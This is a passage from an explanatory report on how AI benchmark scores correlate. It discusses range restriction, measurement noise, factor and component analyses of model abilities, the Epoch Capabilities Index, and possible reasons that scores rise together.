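| 10 | 0.86 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 56% |

The last column assumes jointly normal scores. It also shows why a strong correlation across old and new models is a poor guide for a buyer with a shortlist. Two benchmarks that rank five out of six pairs of models in the same order across the whole market may do so for little more than half the pairs on the shortlist.

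A correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the models' scores. If one study reports 0.9 for models released over six years and another reports 0.4 for this year's best models, the underlying relationship may be the same. This also applies to Epoch AI's matrix, which includes both old and new models.

By the same equations, if the reference is the average of four benchmarks whose specific parts are unrelated, the standard deviation of its specific part falls from 4 to 2. The target's correlation with it rises to 0.91 when the spread of ability is 10, and to 0.50 when the spread is 3. A correlation with an aggregate will therefore usually be higher than one with a single benchmark, so comparing the two directly is misleading.

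### How much of the disagreement is noise

In the example, *u* and *v* could be real differences between the benchmarks or random error. Random error shrinks with more questions or repeated runs, but real differences remain.

The effect of random error depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't error. If the errors on the two benchmarks are unrelated, they add to the variation in each column without adding to what the columns have in common. The observed correlation is then

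$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{rel}_x \times \text{rel}_y}$$

If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.67. Two benchmarks that measure almost the same thing can therefore appear only moderately related.

A test's reliability depends on which models are compared. On a test of 150 questions where a typical model gets 80% right, random error has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 0.90. If their true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the reliability falls to 0.46, and two tests of the same ability with this reliability would correlate at only 0.46. The test would need about 1,600 questions to restore the reliability to 0.90. Comparing similar models therefore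 lowers agreement both because their abilities differ less and because random error makes up a larger share of the variation in their scores.

*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) shows that even a benchmark and a smaller sample of its own questions agree more often about which of two models is better when the difference between the models is larger.

Simple calculations can also underestimate random error. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated runs often vary more than the usual formula for answers scored right or wrong predicts, especially in agentic evaluations. They found signs of this excess variation on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, an agentic benchmark.

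A common way to estimate a benchmark's reliability is to split its questions at random into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. Because each half is shorter than the full test, this correlation, $r$, underestimates the full test's reliability, and the standard adjustment is $2r/(1+r)$. If the halves correlate at 0.67, the estimated reliability of the full test is 0.80. Repeating the whole benchmark with the same questions gives a different figure, because it reflects variation in the models' answers but not the effect of which questions the makers chose.

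With the reliabilities, one can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation. If an agentic benchmark and GPQA correlate at 0.6 among leading models, and their reliabilities among those models are 0.8 and 0.7, the estimated true correlation is 0.6/√0.56, or about 0.80, so some of their disagreement may be real. If both reliabilities are 0.6, the true correlation could be 1, with noise accounting for all the disagreement. The estimate depends on the reliabilities, which are also rough with a dozen models. The formula also assumes that the two benchmarks' errors are unrelated. If the same judge model favours one model's style on both benchmarks, its errors raise the correlation instead of lowering it.

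Perlitz and colleagues used published scores without separating noise from real disagreement, and they name this separation as the main improvement still to make. If a benchmark can't reliably rank its own top three models, there is no reason to expect its ranking of them to match another benchmark's.

Some disagreement comes from how benchmarks are run, rather than from chance or from what they measure. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with HELM's on 14 benchmarks that both had run. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 on ten of them but only 0.25 on the other four, which required a freely written answer to match the expected one exactly. HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not, which probably led to answers in different formats. The two sets of results had only three models in common, so the averages are rough. More questions would not have removed the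 disagreement, because the models' ranking on the same benchmark changed with the prompt.

Desai and colleagues left these four benchmarks out of their main analysis, along with another four on which the best model scored barely higher than the median one. A benchmark that no longer separates models has low reliability, so it will appear to disagree with every other benchmark.

### When the correlation changes sign

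On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation between MATH and MuSR falls from about +0.5 across all the models to −0.64 across the selected 188. Range restriction and noise can bring a positive correlation close to zero, but they can't by themselves make it strongly negative. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the two sets of models having different mixes of sizes. They describe it as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when one looks within groups instead of across them.

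Size could matter because large models tend to be better at both mathematics and long stories. A partial correlation removes this influence. If *s* is model size, then

$$r_{xy \cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

which is roughly the correlation one would expect among models of the same size. Sha and Zhao calculated it for the 3,502 models on the full leaderboard whose number of parameters they could determine. The correlation between MATH and MuSR was then +0.32. Size therefore seems to account for part of the positive correlation, though not all of it.

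In the selected set, size explains almost none of this pair's correlation, which is −0.635 before adjusting for size and −0.625 after. The adjusted correlation is still clearly positive on the full leaderboard, so the two sets appear to differ in more than their mix of sizes. Within the selected set, the correlation is −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among 50 larger ones. On the full leaderboard, it is positive in all seven of the narrower groups that Sha and Zhao examined, some of them defined by size.

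Size affects the other five negative correlations in the selected set quite differently.

| Pair of benchmarks (188 models) | Correlation | With size held constant |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and MuSR | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| GPQA and MATH | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| IFEval and MuSR | −0.31 | −0.61 |
| GPQA and IFEval | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| BBH and MATH | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| IFEval and MMLU-Pro | −0.15 | −0.48 |

Model size accounts for nearly all of the negative correlation between BBH and MATH. For four other pairs, adjusting for model size makes the correlation more negative. This happens when larger models do better on both benchmarks, which partly hides a negative correlation among models of similar size.

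Sha and Zhao suggest that what model size doesn't explain is due to how the models were selected, which favours well-known ones, or to how their developers trained them.

Selection alone can produce a negative correlation. Suppose that scores on two benchmarks have the same standard deviation, and let $V_+$ be the variance of their sum and $V_-$ the variance of their difference. Then

$$r = \frac{V_+ - V_-}{V_+ + V_-}$$

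When two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the sum of their scores, $V_+$, is three times the variance of the difference, $V_-$. Keeping only models with similar sums reduces $V_+$. If the scores are jointly normal, $V_-$ stays the same, so the correlation falls to zero when $V_+$ equals $V_-$ and becomes negative as $V_+$ shrinks further. It reaches −0.64 when the standard deviation of the sum is about 27% of its original value.

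The reason is that if two models have the same total and one is better at MATH, the other must be better at MuSR. Nobody has shown that this explains the result for the 188 models, but it could easily affect a buyer's shortlist. If the shortlisted models have nearly the same leaderboard average, some of the benchmarks in that average will probably correlate negatively across the shortlist, even if they correlate positively everywhere else.

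### Models that are near-copies of one another

Many of the Open LLM Leaderboard's entries are fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained a little further, for example on conversations or code. Fine-tuning often leaves most of a model's strengths and weaknesses in place. The more than 8,400 model evaluations across the 22 benchmarks in Sha and Zhao's wider survey came from only about 700 model families.

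Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several members of each household, and their usual formula gives a rough idea of its size. If *n* models come in families of *m*, and *c* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between families, the models carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 models in families of 12 and a *c* of 0.8, this is about 122. The formula is for estimating an average, so for a correlation it is only a guide. Still, a confidence interval that treats all 1,200 as independent would be far too narrow.

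Near-copies can also change the correlation itself, since a family with 300 entries has 300 times the influence of a model with one entry. If many pairs are two versions of the same model, Kendall's tau depends heavily on differences that are mostly noise.

One solution is to remove the copies. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 114 models from 2023 to 2026. It records which questions each model answered correctly and excludes any pair of models whose records correlate at 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation is 0.78. This method doesn't require knowing a model's ancestry, which developers sometimes don't disclose, but it could exclude two models that were built separately and happen to fail on the same questions.

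A simpler filter is to keep only a leaderboard's official models. For most of its tests, *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* starts from the 470 models that the Open LLM Leaderboard tagged as official, about a tenth of the total. This should exclude most hobbyists' variants, but official models from the same developer can still be closely related.

Desai and colleagues instead keep related models and account for them when estimating uncertainty. Their 53 models belong to 31 families. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 53 models at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the correlation, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the correlation varies. By contrast, Desai and colleagues draw whole families, so related models are always included or left out together. If a result depends on one large family, it changes sharply in samples without that family, which widens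 the confidence interval. They also repeat the analysis separately for 27 models released before October 2024 and 26 released after, and the main findings hold in both groups.

Drawing whole families works only if there are enough of them. It also treats different families as independent, which they may not be if their developers trained them on much of the same text.

### Small comparisons in recent papers

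Many papers that introduce a benchmark still compare it with others on only a handful of models. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 14 dialogue games, including Taboo and Wordle, in 30 languages. A model's score combines how often it finishes a game without breaking the rules and how well it plays. For five of the models, the paper compares the English scores with four outside rankings: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), GPQA Diamond, HLE (a set of very hard academic questions) and BrowseComp (which requires a model to find obscure information on the web).

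| Outside benchmark | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered alike, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.60 | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.40 | 7 |
| HLE | 0.20 | 6 |
| BrowseComp | 0.00 | 5 |

Agreement falls as the outside test becomes less like a conversation. Hakimov and colleagues say this would be expected if the games measure something that existing benchmarks miss. They note that the figures are descriptive and not statistically significant, and that the outside scores come from the models' developers, who didn't all test the same way.

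The caution is justified, because two unrelated rankings of five models have a tau of 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. The highest and lowest taus in the table, 0.60 and 0.00, differ by the order of only three pairs of models. Much of the disagreement also comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which is third of the five in the games but 91st on LMArena. If it is last of the five on LMArena and the other four are in the same order in both rankings, the two pairs ordered differently both involve it. Its English score was 68.2, and the next two models scored 65.6 and 64.8. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once and warn against reading much into small differences, so another run could have changed the order of these three.

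*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which eight models write questions for one another, answer them and mark the answers. The researchers wanted to show that the resulting rankings are reliable, so they looked for high agreement with established benchmarks. The Spearman correlations were 0.71 with AIME 2024, 0.74 with MATH-500, 0.81 with HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) and 0.93 with LiveCodeBench.

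These figures are encouraging but imprecise. With eight models, the 95% interval by the usual approximation is about 0 to 0.94 for a correlation of 0.71, and about 0.65 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.93. So it isn't clear that the system agrees better with established programming tests than with mathematics tests. The real uncertainty is even larger, because three of the eight models come from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek.

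More models would help both papers, and Hakimov and colleagues already had them. If they had run all nine of their models on GPQA Diamond themselves, they could have compared 36 pairs instead of ten, with all the scores obtained in the same way.

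## How many separate abilities do benchmark scores show?

Estimates of the number of separate abilities behind a collection of benchmarks range from one to eight, and a raw estimate for a single programming benchmark is 33. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method, models and scores. If a single ability lay behind every benchmark, one score from almost any long test would describe a model, whereas eight separate abilities would take at least eight scores to describe fully.

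### Components and factors

The eigenvalue of a principal component is its variance across the models. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of *K* benchmarks add up to *K*. If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.7, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3 and the other nine are 0.3 each. The first component then accounts for 73% of the variance.

Principal components divide up all the variation in the scores, including random error and anything peculiar to one benchmark. Factor analysis tries to set that part aside. In its simplest form, it assumes that the standardised score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

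$$z_{ij} = \ell_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's position on a factor that all the benchmarks share, and $\ell_j$, the loading, is how strongly benchmark *j* depends on that factor. The term $e_{ij}$ covers everything specific to the benchmark, including error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal components have no such term. If the specific parts are unrelated, benchmarks *j* and *k* correlate at $\ell_j \ell_k$, and the factor accounts for $\ell_j^2$ of the variation in benchmark *j*. In the example, every loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variation instead of 73%.

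The gap between the first component's share and a single factor's share is wider when there are few benchmarks. If every pair correlates at *r*, a single factor accounts for *r* of the variation, but the first component accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*, where *K* is the number of benchmarks. Even with four unrelated benchmarks, the first component accounts for 25% of the variation. An 80% share therefore indicates a weaker common factor with four benchmarks than with forty.

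Effective dimensionality combines all the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ into one number:

$$\text{ED} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

It is 1 if a single component has all the variation, and *K* if *K* components share it equally. Two benchmarks have eigenvalues of 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, so their effective dimensionality is 2/(1 + *r*²). On the Open LLM Leaderboard this gives 1.04 for BBH and MMLU-Pro, which correlate at 0.96, and 1.81 for IFEval and MuSR, which correlate at 0.32. For *K* benchmarks the formula becomes

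$$\text{ED} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation over all pairs.

Effective dimensionality isn't a count of abilities. The ten benchmarks in the example have an effective dimensionality of 1.85, although only one factor connects them and the rest of the variation could be noise. The measure also doesn't depend on the sign of a correlation, so two benchmarks that rank models in nearly opposite orders look as redundant as two that rank them similarly.

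### Telling real components from chance

A simple rule, named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. But even unrelated benchmarks never correlate at exactly zero in a real sample, so at least one eigenvalue will exceed 1 by chance. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) rejects the rule because it tends to keep too many factors.

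Parallel analysis estimates how large the eigenvalues would get by chance. The researcher shuffles each column of the score matrix separately, which breaks any connection between benchmarks but leaves each benchmark's set of scores unchanged, and recalculates the eigenvalues. After thousands of shuffles, the researcher keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the corresponding shuffled ones.

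Parallel analysis sets a high threshold when there are few models. Krakauer applied it to several small sets of benchmarks. With 22 models and four benchmarks, the first component had to account for 45% of the variation to pass. With seven models, it had to account for 64%. In another set, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would have kept that component, but parallel analysis rejected it because the threshold was 1.92.

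Another approach is to hide some known scores, estimate them from the rest using one component, then two, then three, and see which number gives the smallest error. The error is larger with too few components, because they miss real patterns, and with too many, because they fit noise. This method works on a table with gaps, but it may find fewer components than exist, since a real third ability would go unnoticed if the scores were too sparse to estimate it well.

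### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A method that balances fit against simplicity indicated three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variation), language modelling (predicting the next piece of text, 31%) and reasoning (17%).

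The estimates were unreliable because there were nearly as many tasks as models. One standard measure of misfit was 0.26, and researchers usually want 0.08 or less. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks similarly. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them.

The language-modelling factor probably depends partly on the models of the time. The sample included both models trained to follow instructions and models without that training. Instruction training correlated at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor and +0.44 with reasoning. A table with only finished chatbots and no tests of raw text prediction would be unlikely to show such a factor.

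The best-known result supporting a single factor comes from Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 entries on the first Open LLM Leaderboard and cut them to 591, mainly by removing near-copies. Each model had scores on 12 tests, nine of them drawn from MMLU. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking different ability tests. Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

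In later papers, Krakauer says this general factor explains 66% of the variation, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite 85% for the same 591 models. The journal article supports the lower figure, because the squared loadings of the 12 tests add up to 7.87, and 7.87/12 is 65.6%. The 85% comes from an earlier version by Ilić alone, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), which used just over 20 subtests, all but three from MMLU, and 1,232 models, without removing near-copies.

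The average correlation in the earlier data was higher, at 0.84. The 2024 article also has a second, weaker factor for knowledge and reading tests, which takes some of the shared variation away from the general factor. Parallel analysis suggested two factors for the earlier data, but Ilić kept only one. It suggested one for the later data, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, so Ilić and Gignac added a second. They also acknowledge that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the general factor.

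*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar share for a wider set of benchmarks. Across 156 models and ten common benchmarks, parallel analysis found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in scores.

### Eight factors

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found a much higher number in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and identified eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

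Their method favours a high count of factors. They chose the number using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors account for 85% of the variation, and they treated the factors as uncorrelated. Researchers usually rotate factors, redividing the shared variation so that each task depends mainly on one of them. Ilić warned that a general factor can't emerge if the rotated factors must remain uncorrelated. Rotation then splits the variation common to all the tasks among the separate factors.

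Some of the eight factors are also weak. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is 0.38, so the factor explains only about 14% of the variation in the task most strongly related to it.

The eight factors nevertheless don't depend on a few particular models or tasks. Removing a random 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees, and removing any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. This doesn't settle whether eight is the right number, and Maimon and colleagues don't claim that it is the only correct one.

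They also repeated the analysis with principal components. Models' scores on the corresponding components and factors correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73, whereas Ilić had found a correlation of 0.99 between the two methods for the general factor alone. The choice of method seems to matter little for the largest dimension but a great deal for the smaller ones.

The smaller dimensions may help explain what a model is good at, but using them did not produce a better overall score. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the human votes in Chatbot Arena, compared with about 0.86 for a plain average of the task scores.

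### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension from the start. Epoch AI uses it to put models on one scale even if they took different tests, and it now combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. In the index, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*, as a fraction of the maximum, is

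$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one two units above should score 88%. The curve flattens at both ends, as real scores do near zero and 100%.

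The index can place two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models link the tests they took. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, calls this stitching benchmarks together. On this scale, capabilities rise roughly in a straight line over time, although the method doesn't use release dates.

Epoch AI reports that scores predicted from the index match the actual scores very well, and treats this as evidence that one dimension is a good approximation. But some of the match comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. If every model does worse on research-level mathematics than on school arithmetic, a formula that includes each benchmark's difficulty will predict many scores well even if it captures little about how the models differ.

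A similar problem may affect *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), which reports that one component accounts for 95% of the variation across 23 cybersecurity tasks and ten models. The paper describes standardising the columns of a 23-by-10 matrix. If those columns are the models, the 95% mostly means that the models scored low on the same tasks, and the ranking of the models could still differ from task to task.

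Epoch AI's component analysis of how models differ on each benchmark covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for only about half of the variation, much less than in the studies of MMLU subjects. This is to be expected, because the collection includes tests as different as video understanding, operating a computer and playing games, which share less variation. The benchmarks' weights on the first component are all positive and fairly similar.

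The second component is borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gives positive weights to agentic benchmarks such as The Agent Company (office work) and OSWorld (operating a computer), and negative ones to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, hence its nickname, "Claudiness".

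Missing scores make the second component less certain. Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models, then compared the completed table with randomly generated data. Estimating scores this way can create patterns that random data lack, which could push a borderline component over the threshold. It could also smooth away real differences between similar models and push a component below the threshold.

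The Epoch Capabilities Index's single dimension is a modeling choice, and *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the index with four. It also uses more benchmarks and treats each setting of a model's thinking effort as a separate model.

### Two components in a sparse table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos dealt with the missing scores more directly, by hiding some of the known scores in their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks and trying to recover them. Their procedure fills the gaps with rough guesses, summarises the completed table with a fixed number of components, uses the summary to improve the guesses, and repeats until the guesses settle. The error was lowest with two components and rose with more. Two components also worked best for predicting newer models' scores from patterns in older models' scores.

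They then checked parts of the table that had no gaps.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

None of these blocks has both many models and many benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last row has only six models, which can differ along at most five independent directions however many benchmarks are used, so two components would account for at least 40% of its variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also subtracted each benchmark's average without dividing by its standard deviation, which gave more weight to benchmarks with widely spread scores. The hidden-score test is better evidence because it uses the whole table and penalises unnecessary components.

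To interpret the two components, they filled in the missing scores with estimates and standardised the result. The first component orders models by general strength, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the top and small or old models at the bottom. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on this component. Because most of the scores were estimates, they repeated the check using only published scores, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the component.

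The second component separates kinds of work, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web search by agents at the other. It has little to do with overall strength. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, ranks above GPT-5.5 on this component.

This component partly resembles Claudiness. Four of its top five models are versions of Claude, and mathematics is again at the opposite end. But agentic tasks are at Claude's end in Epoch AI's analysis and partly at the other end here.

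Claude 3.5 Sonnet's age may be part of the explanation. The model dates from 2024, but the mathematics tests with the most extreme weights are contests from 2026, so its scores on them are probably estimates. Together, the two analyses support a second dimension related to developers' priorities, but they don't agree well enough to define it.

Two components are enough to make useful predictions of missing scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor called BenchPress on them. This is a weaker claim than saying models have only two abilities.

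### Items or totals

These studies all analyse total scores on tasks or benchmarks, whereas Sha and Zhao mostly used individual items in their survey of 22 benchmarks. They recorded whether each model passed each item, subtracted the item's average pass rate so that differences in difficulty would not dominate, and then calculated effective dimensionality.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Effective dimensionality | First component |
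|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (instruct version) | 1,140 | 126 | 33.0 | 15% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 | 47 | 6.8 | 36% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 52 | 6.2 | 37% |
| BFCL | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 81% |

Most of the 33 dimensions found in BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, probably aren't separate abilities. It has far more dimensions than the other benchmarks, but right-or-wrong items can correlate weakly even when they measure exactly the same thing. Suppose a single ability fully determines which items a model passes, and nine in ten models pass an easy item while one in ten pass a hard one. Every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one, but the Pearson correlation between the two is only 0.11. A set of such items at many levels of difficulty will seem to have many dimensions.

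Sha and Zhao therefore warn against reading the raw values as counts. Correcting for the right-or-wrong format roughly halves them. In the other main version of BigCodeBench, which has a raw value of 29, only eight components passed a parallel analysis. When they split the models into random halves, the first component was much the same in both (a correlation of 0.86) and the second was fairly similar (0.69), but the rest were not similar. Three components were enough to reproduce the benchmark's ranking of models almost perfectly.

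Comparisons of effective dimensionality between benchmarks are more reliable than the values themselves. When Sha and Zhao cut six benchmarks to 300 items and 50 models each, the order of the benchmarks did not change. BigCodeBench's value fell from 28.9 to 19.7, while SWE-bench Verified's fell only from 7.9 to 7.5.

Topic variety has surprisingly little effect on the effective dimensionality of benchmark scores. It is about 18 for 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all use the same software library, pandas, and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries.

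A test's effective dimensionality can differ several-fold depending on whether it is calculated from individual questions or from total scores. For MMLU-Pro, it is 6.8 when each question is a separate column but 1.1 when each of the 14 subjects is. Averaging hundreds of questions removes most of the noise. The subjects have an average correlation of 0.95, and by the formula above, 14 columns with that average correlation have an effective dimensionality of 1.10.

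Analyzing totals instead of individual items can also make a test look more varied. In BFCL, the second component accounts for 26% of the variation across categories but only 5% across items. One likely reason is that a small, unusual category counts as much as a large one when categories are analyzed, but hardly counts when items are. Totals are better for choosing between whole benchmarks, because those are the scores being compared, while shortening a benchmark requires item-level results.

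### Recent models and strong models

The number of abilities that scores appear to show depends as much on the range of models as on the kind of score. In the earlier example of range restriction, comparing only similar models lowered the correlation between two benchmarks from 0.86 to 0.36. If every pair among ten benchmarks were correlated at these levels, the same change would raise effective dimensionality from 1.3 to 4.6.

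This complicates Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened since early 2024. Krakauer divided models by release date and calculated the first component for each period. One set of benchmarks was MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, and a second added GPQA Diamond.

| Release period | First component, four benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
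| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figure fell from 92% to 64%, but the 64% comes from only four models. Unrelated benchmarks would reach 64% about one time in 20 even with seven models, and more often with four. Parallel analysis can't test a group this small, and Krakauer describes the apparent second factor there as suggestive.

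The fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks has better support, because each period has seven models and the first component passes parallel analysis in both. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers adopted different designs and trained models specifically for code. A narrower range of ability among the models could produce the same result. If all pairs of benchmarks correlate equally, the two shares correspond to correlations of 0.90 and about 0.71. In the range-restriction example, the correlation would fall that far if the spread of ability shrank by a little under half.

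Some shrinkage is likely because the later period covers only six months, compared with 13 for the earlier one, and because the models' average score rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for differences on the easier tests. Krakauer argues that models released within a few months of one another have little shared improvement to inflate the first component, but that argument applies more to the six-month period than to the 13-month one.

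Release dates account for some of the correlation between scores in the data as a whole. Krakauer took all 19 models with scores on the five benchmarks and removed the part of each score that its release date predicted. The first component then explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%, and was still the only one to pass parallel analysis.

Sha and Zhao used far more models, the 4,576 on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. They sorted them by average score and calculated effective dimensionality over the six benchmarks for 500 neighbouring models at a time. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle and rose to 2.52 among the strongest. In repeated samples of 300 models, it averaged 2.68 in the strongest group and 1.60 in the upper-middle group, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.35 for the difference.

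Range restriction is a less convincing explanation here, because the models within each group have similar averages. Models also tend to be sparser at the very top, so the top 500 would normally cover a wider range of ability than 500 from the middle. Sha and Zhao suggest that the leading models are more varied because some developers concentrated on reasoning, others on following instructions and others on knowledge. Their interval is too narrow because many entries are near-copies of one another, but the difference is large enough that it could well remain after a correction.

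Krakauer's result and the leaderboard result therefore support the same conclusion, and the leaderboard result deserves more weight. It concerns open models on six fairly conventional tests, so it doesn't show how many dimensions separate the newest commercial models. The 2.68 figure is an effective dimensionality, not a count of dimensions, and some of it could come from noise in the scores of closely matched models.

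## Why do models that do well on one benchmark do well on others?

A model that leads on both a coding test and a mathematics test may have one ability that helps with both, or its developer may have had enough money to train it for each. The difference matters most to people who want a model for work that no benchmark covers. If one ability lies behind all the scores, the best models on existing benchmarks should also do well on that work. If developers raise each score separately, high scores may not carry over, because developers may not have trained their models for that work.

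### Five possible causes

At least five things could make benchmark scores rise and fall together, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| One ability transfers between tasks | Training on one kind of task improves a model on unrelated ones |
| Larger, newer models are better at everything | Correlations shrink among models of the same size and age |
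| Models learn from much the same text | Models do well on whatever the text covers and badly on what it lacks |
| Developers train for every known benchmark | Correlations are weaker for tasks that developers did not expect |
| Test questions leaked into the training data | Scores fall on new questions of the same kind |

Several of these causes can act together. A larger model might do better on everything because its size gives it a more general ability or lets it memorise more about every subject.

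Krakauer notes that developers train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, which could produce correlations between benchmarks without any shared mechanism inside the models. This happens only if some models learn more from the text than others, perhaps because they are larger or trained for longer, since text that every model has learned equally well can't make some models better than others. Web text covers both chemistry and law, so a model that learns more from it would improve at both, even if neither skill helps with the other.

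Leaked questions raise the correlation between two benchmarks only if the models trained on one benchmark's questions also tended to be trained on the other's. If the two benchmarks leaked into different models' training data, the correlation would fall.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish leaks from a growing practice they call training on the test task. A developer adds relevant material to the training data without using the test's own questions, such as arithmetic problems for a model that will be tested on GSM8K. They don't regard this as misconduct, but they argue that it may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

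Developers have a strong incentive to do this for every well-known benchmark. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses leaderboards as games in which developers compete by choosing how to train. It proves that with current benchmarks these games have no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever the developers are doing, at least one of them could gain by changing strategy alone.

### Deep and contingent worlds

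Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two worlds that could each produce the scores we see. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Developers pay to improve all of these abilities because customers want models that can do many things.

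AI systems have varied in how broad their abilities are. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models mostly learned to predict the next piece of loosely filtered web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The earlier formula for a single factor, $z_{ij} = \ell_j f_i + e_{ij}$, describes both the deep world and the contingent world. The factor $f_i$ can be the model's general ability, as in the deep world, or the resources that the developer put into the model, as in the contingent world, provided that more resources improve every ability. The correlations between benchmarks are the same either way, so we can't use them to tell which of the two $f_i$ is.

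The same pattern can arise without any common term if, as Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916, tests draw on overlapping sets of separate processes. Suppose there are *N* equally important processes and benchmark *j* draws on a random share $p_j$ of them. Two benchmarks then have about $N p_j p_k$ processes in common, and their correlation is roughly

$$\frac{N p_j p_k}{\sqrt{N p_j \times N p_k}} = \sqrt{p_j p_k}$$

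If every benchmark draws on 70% of the same set of processes, every pair of benchmarks will correlate at about 0.7. A factor analysis would then find one general factor, even if there were thousands of separate processes.

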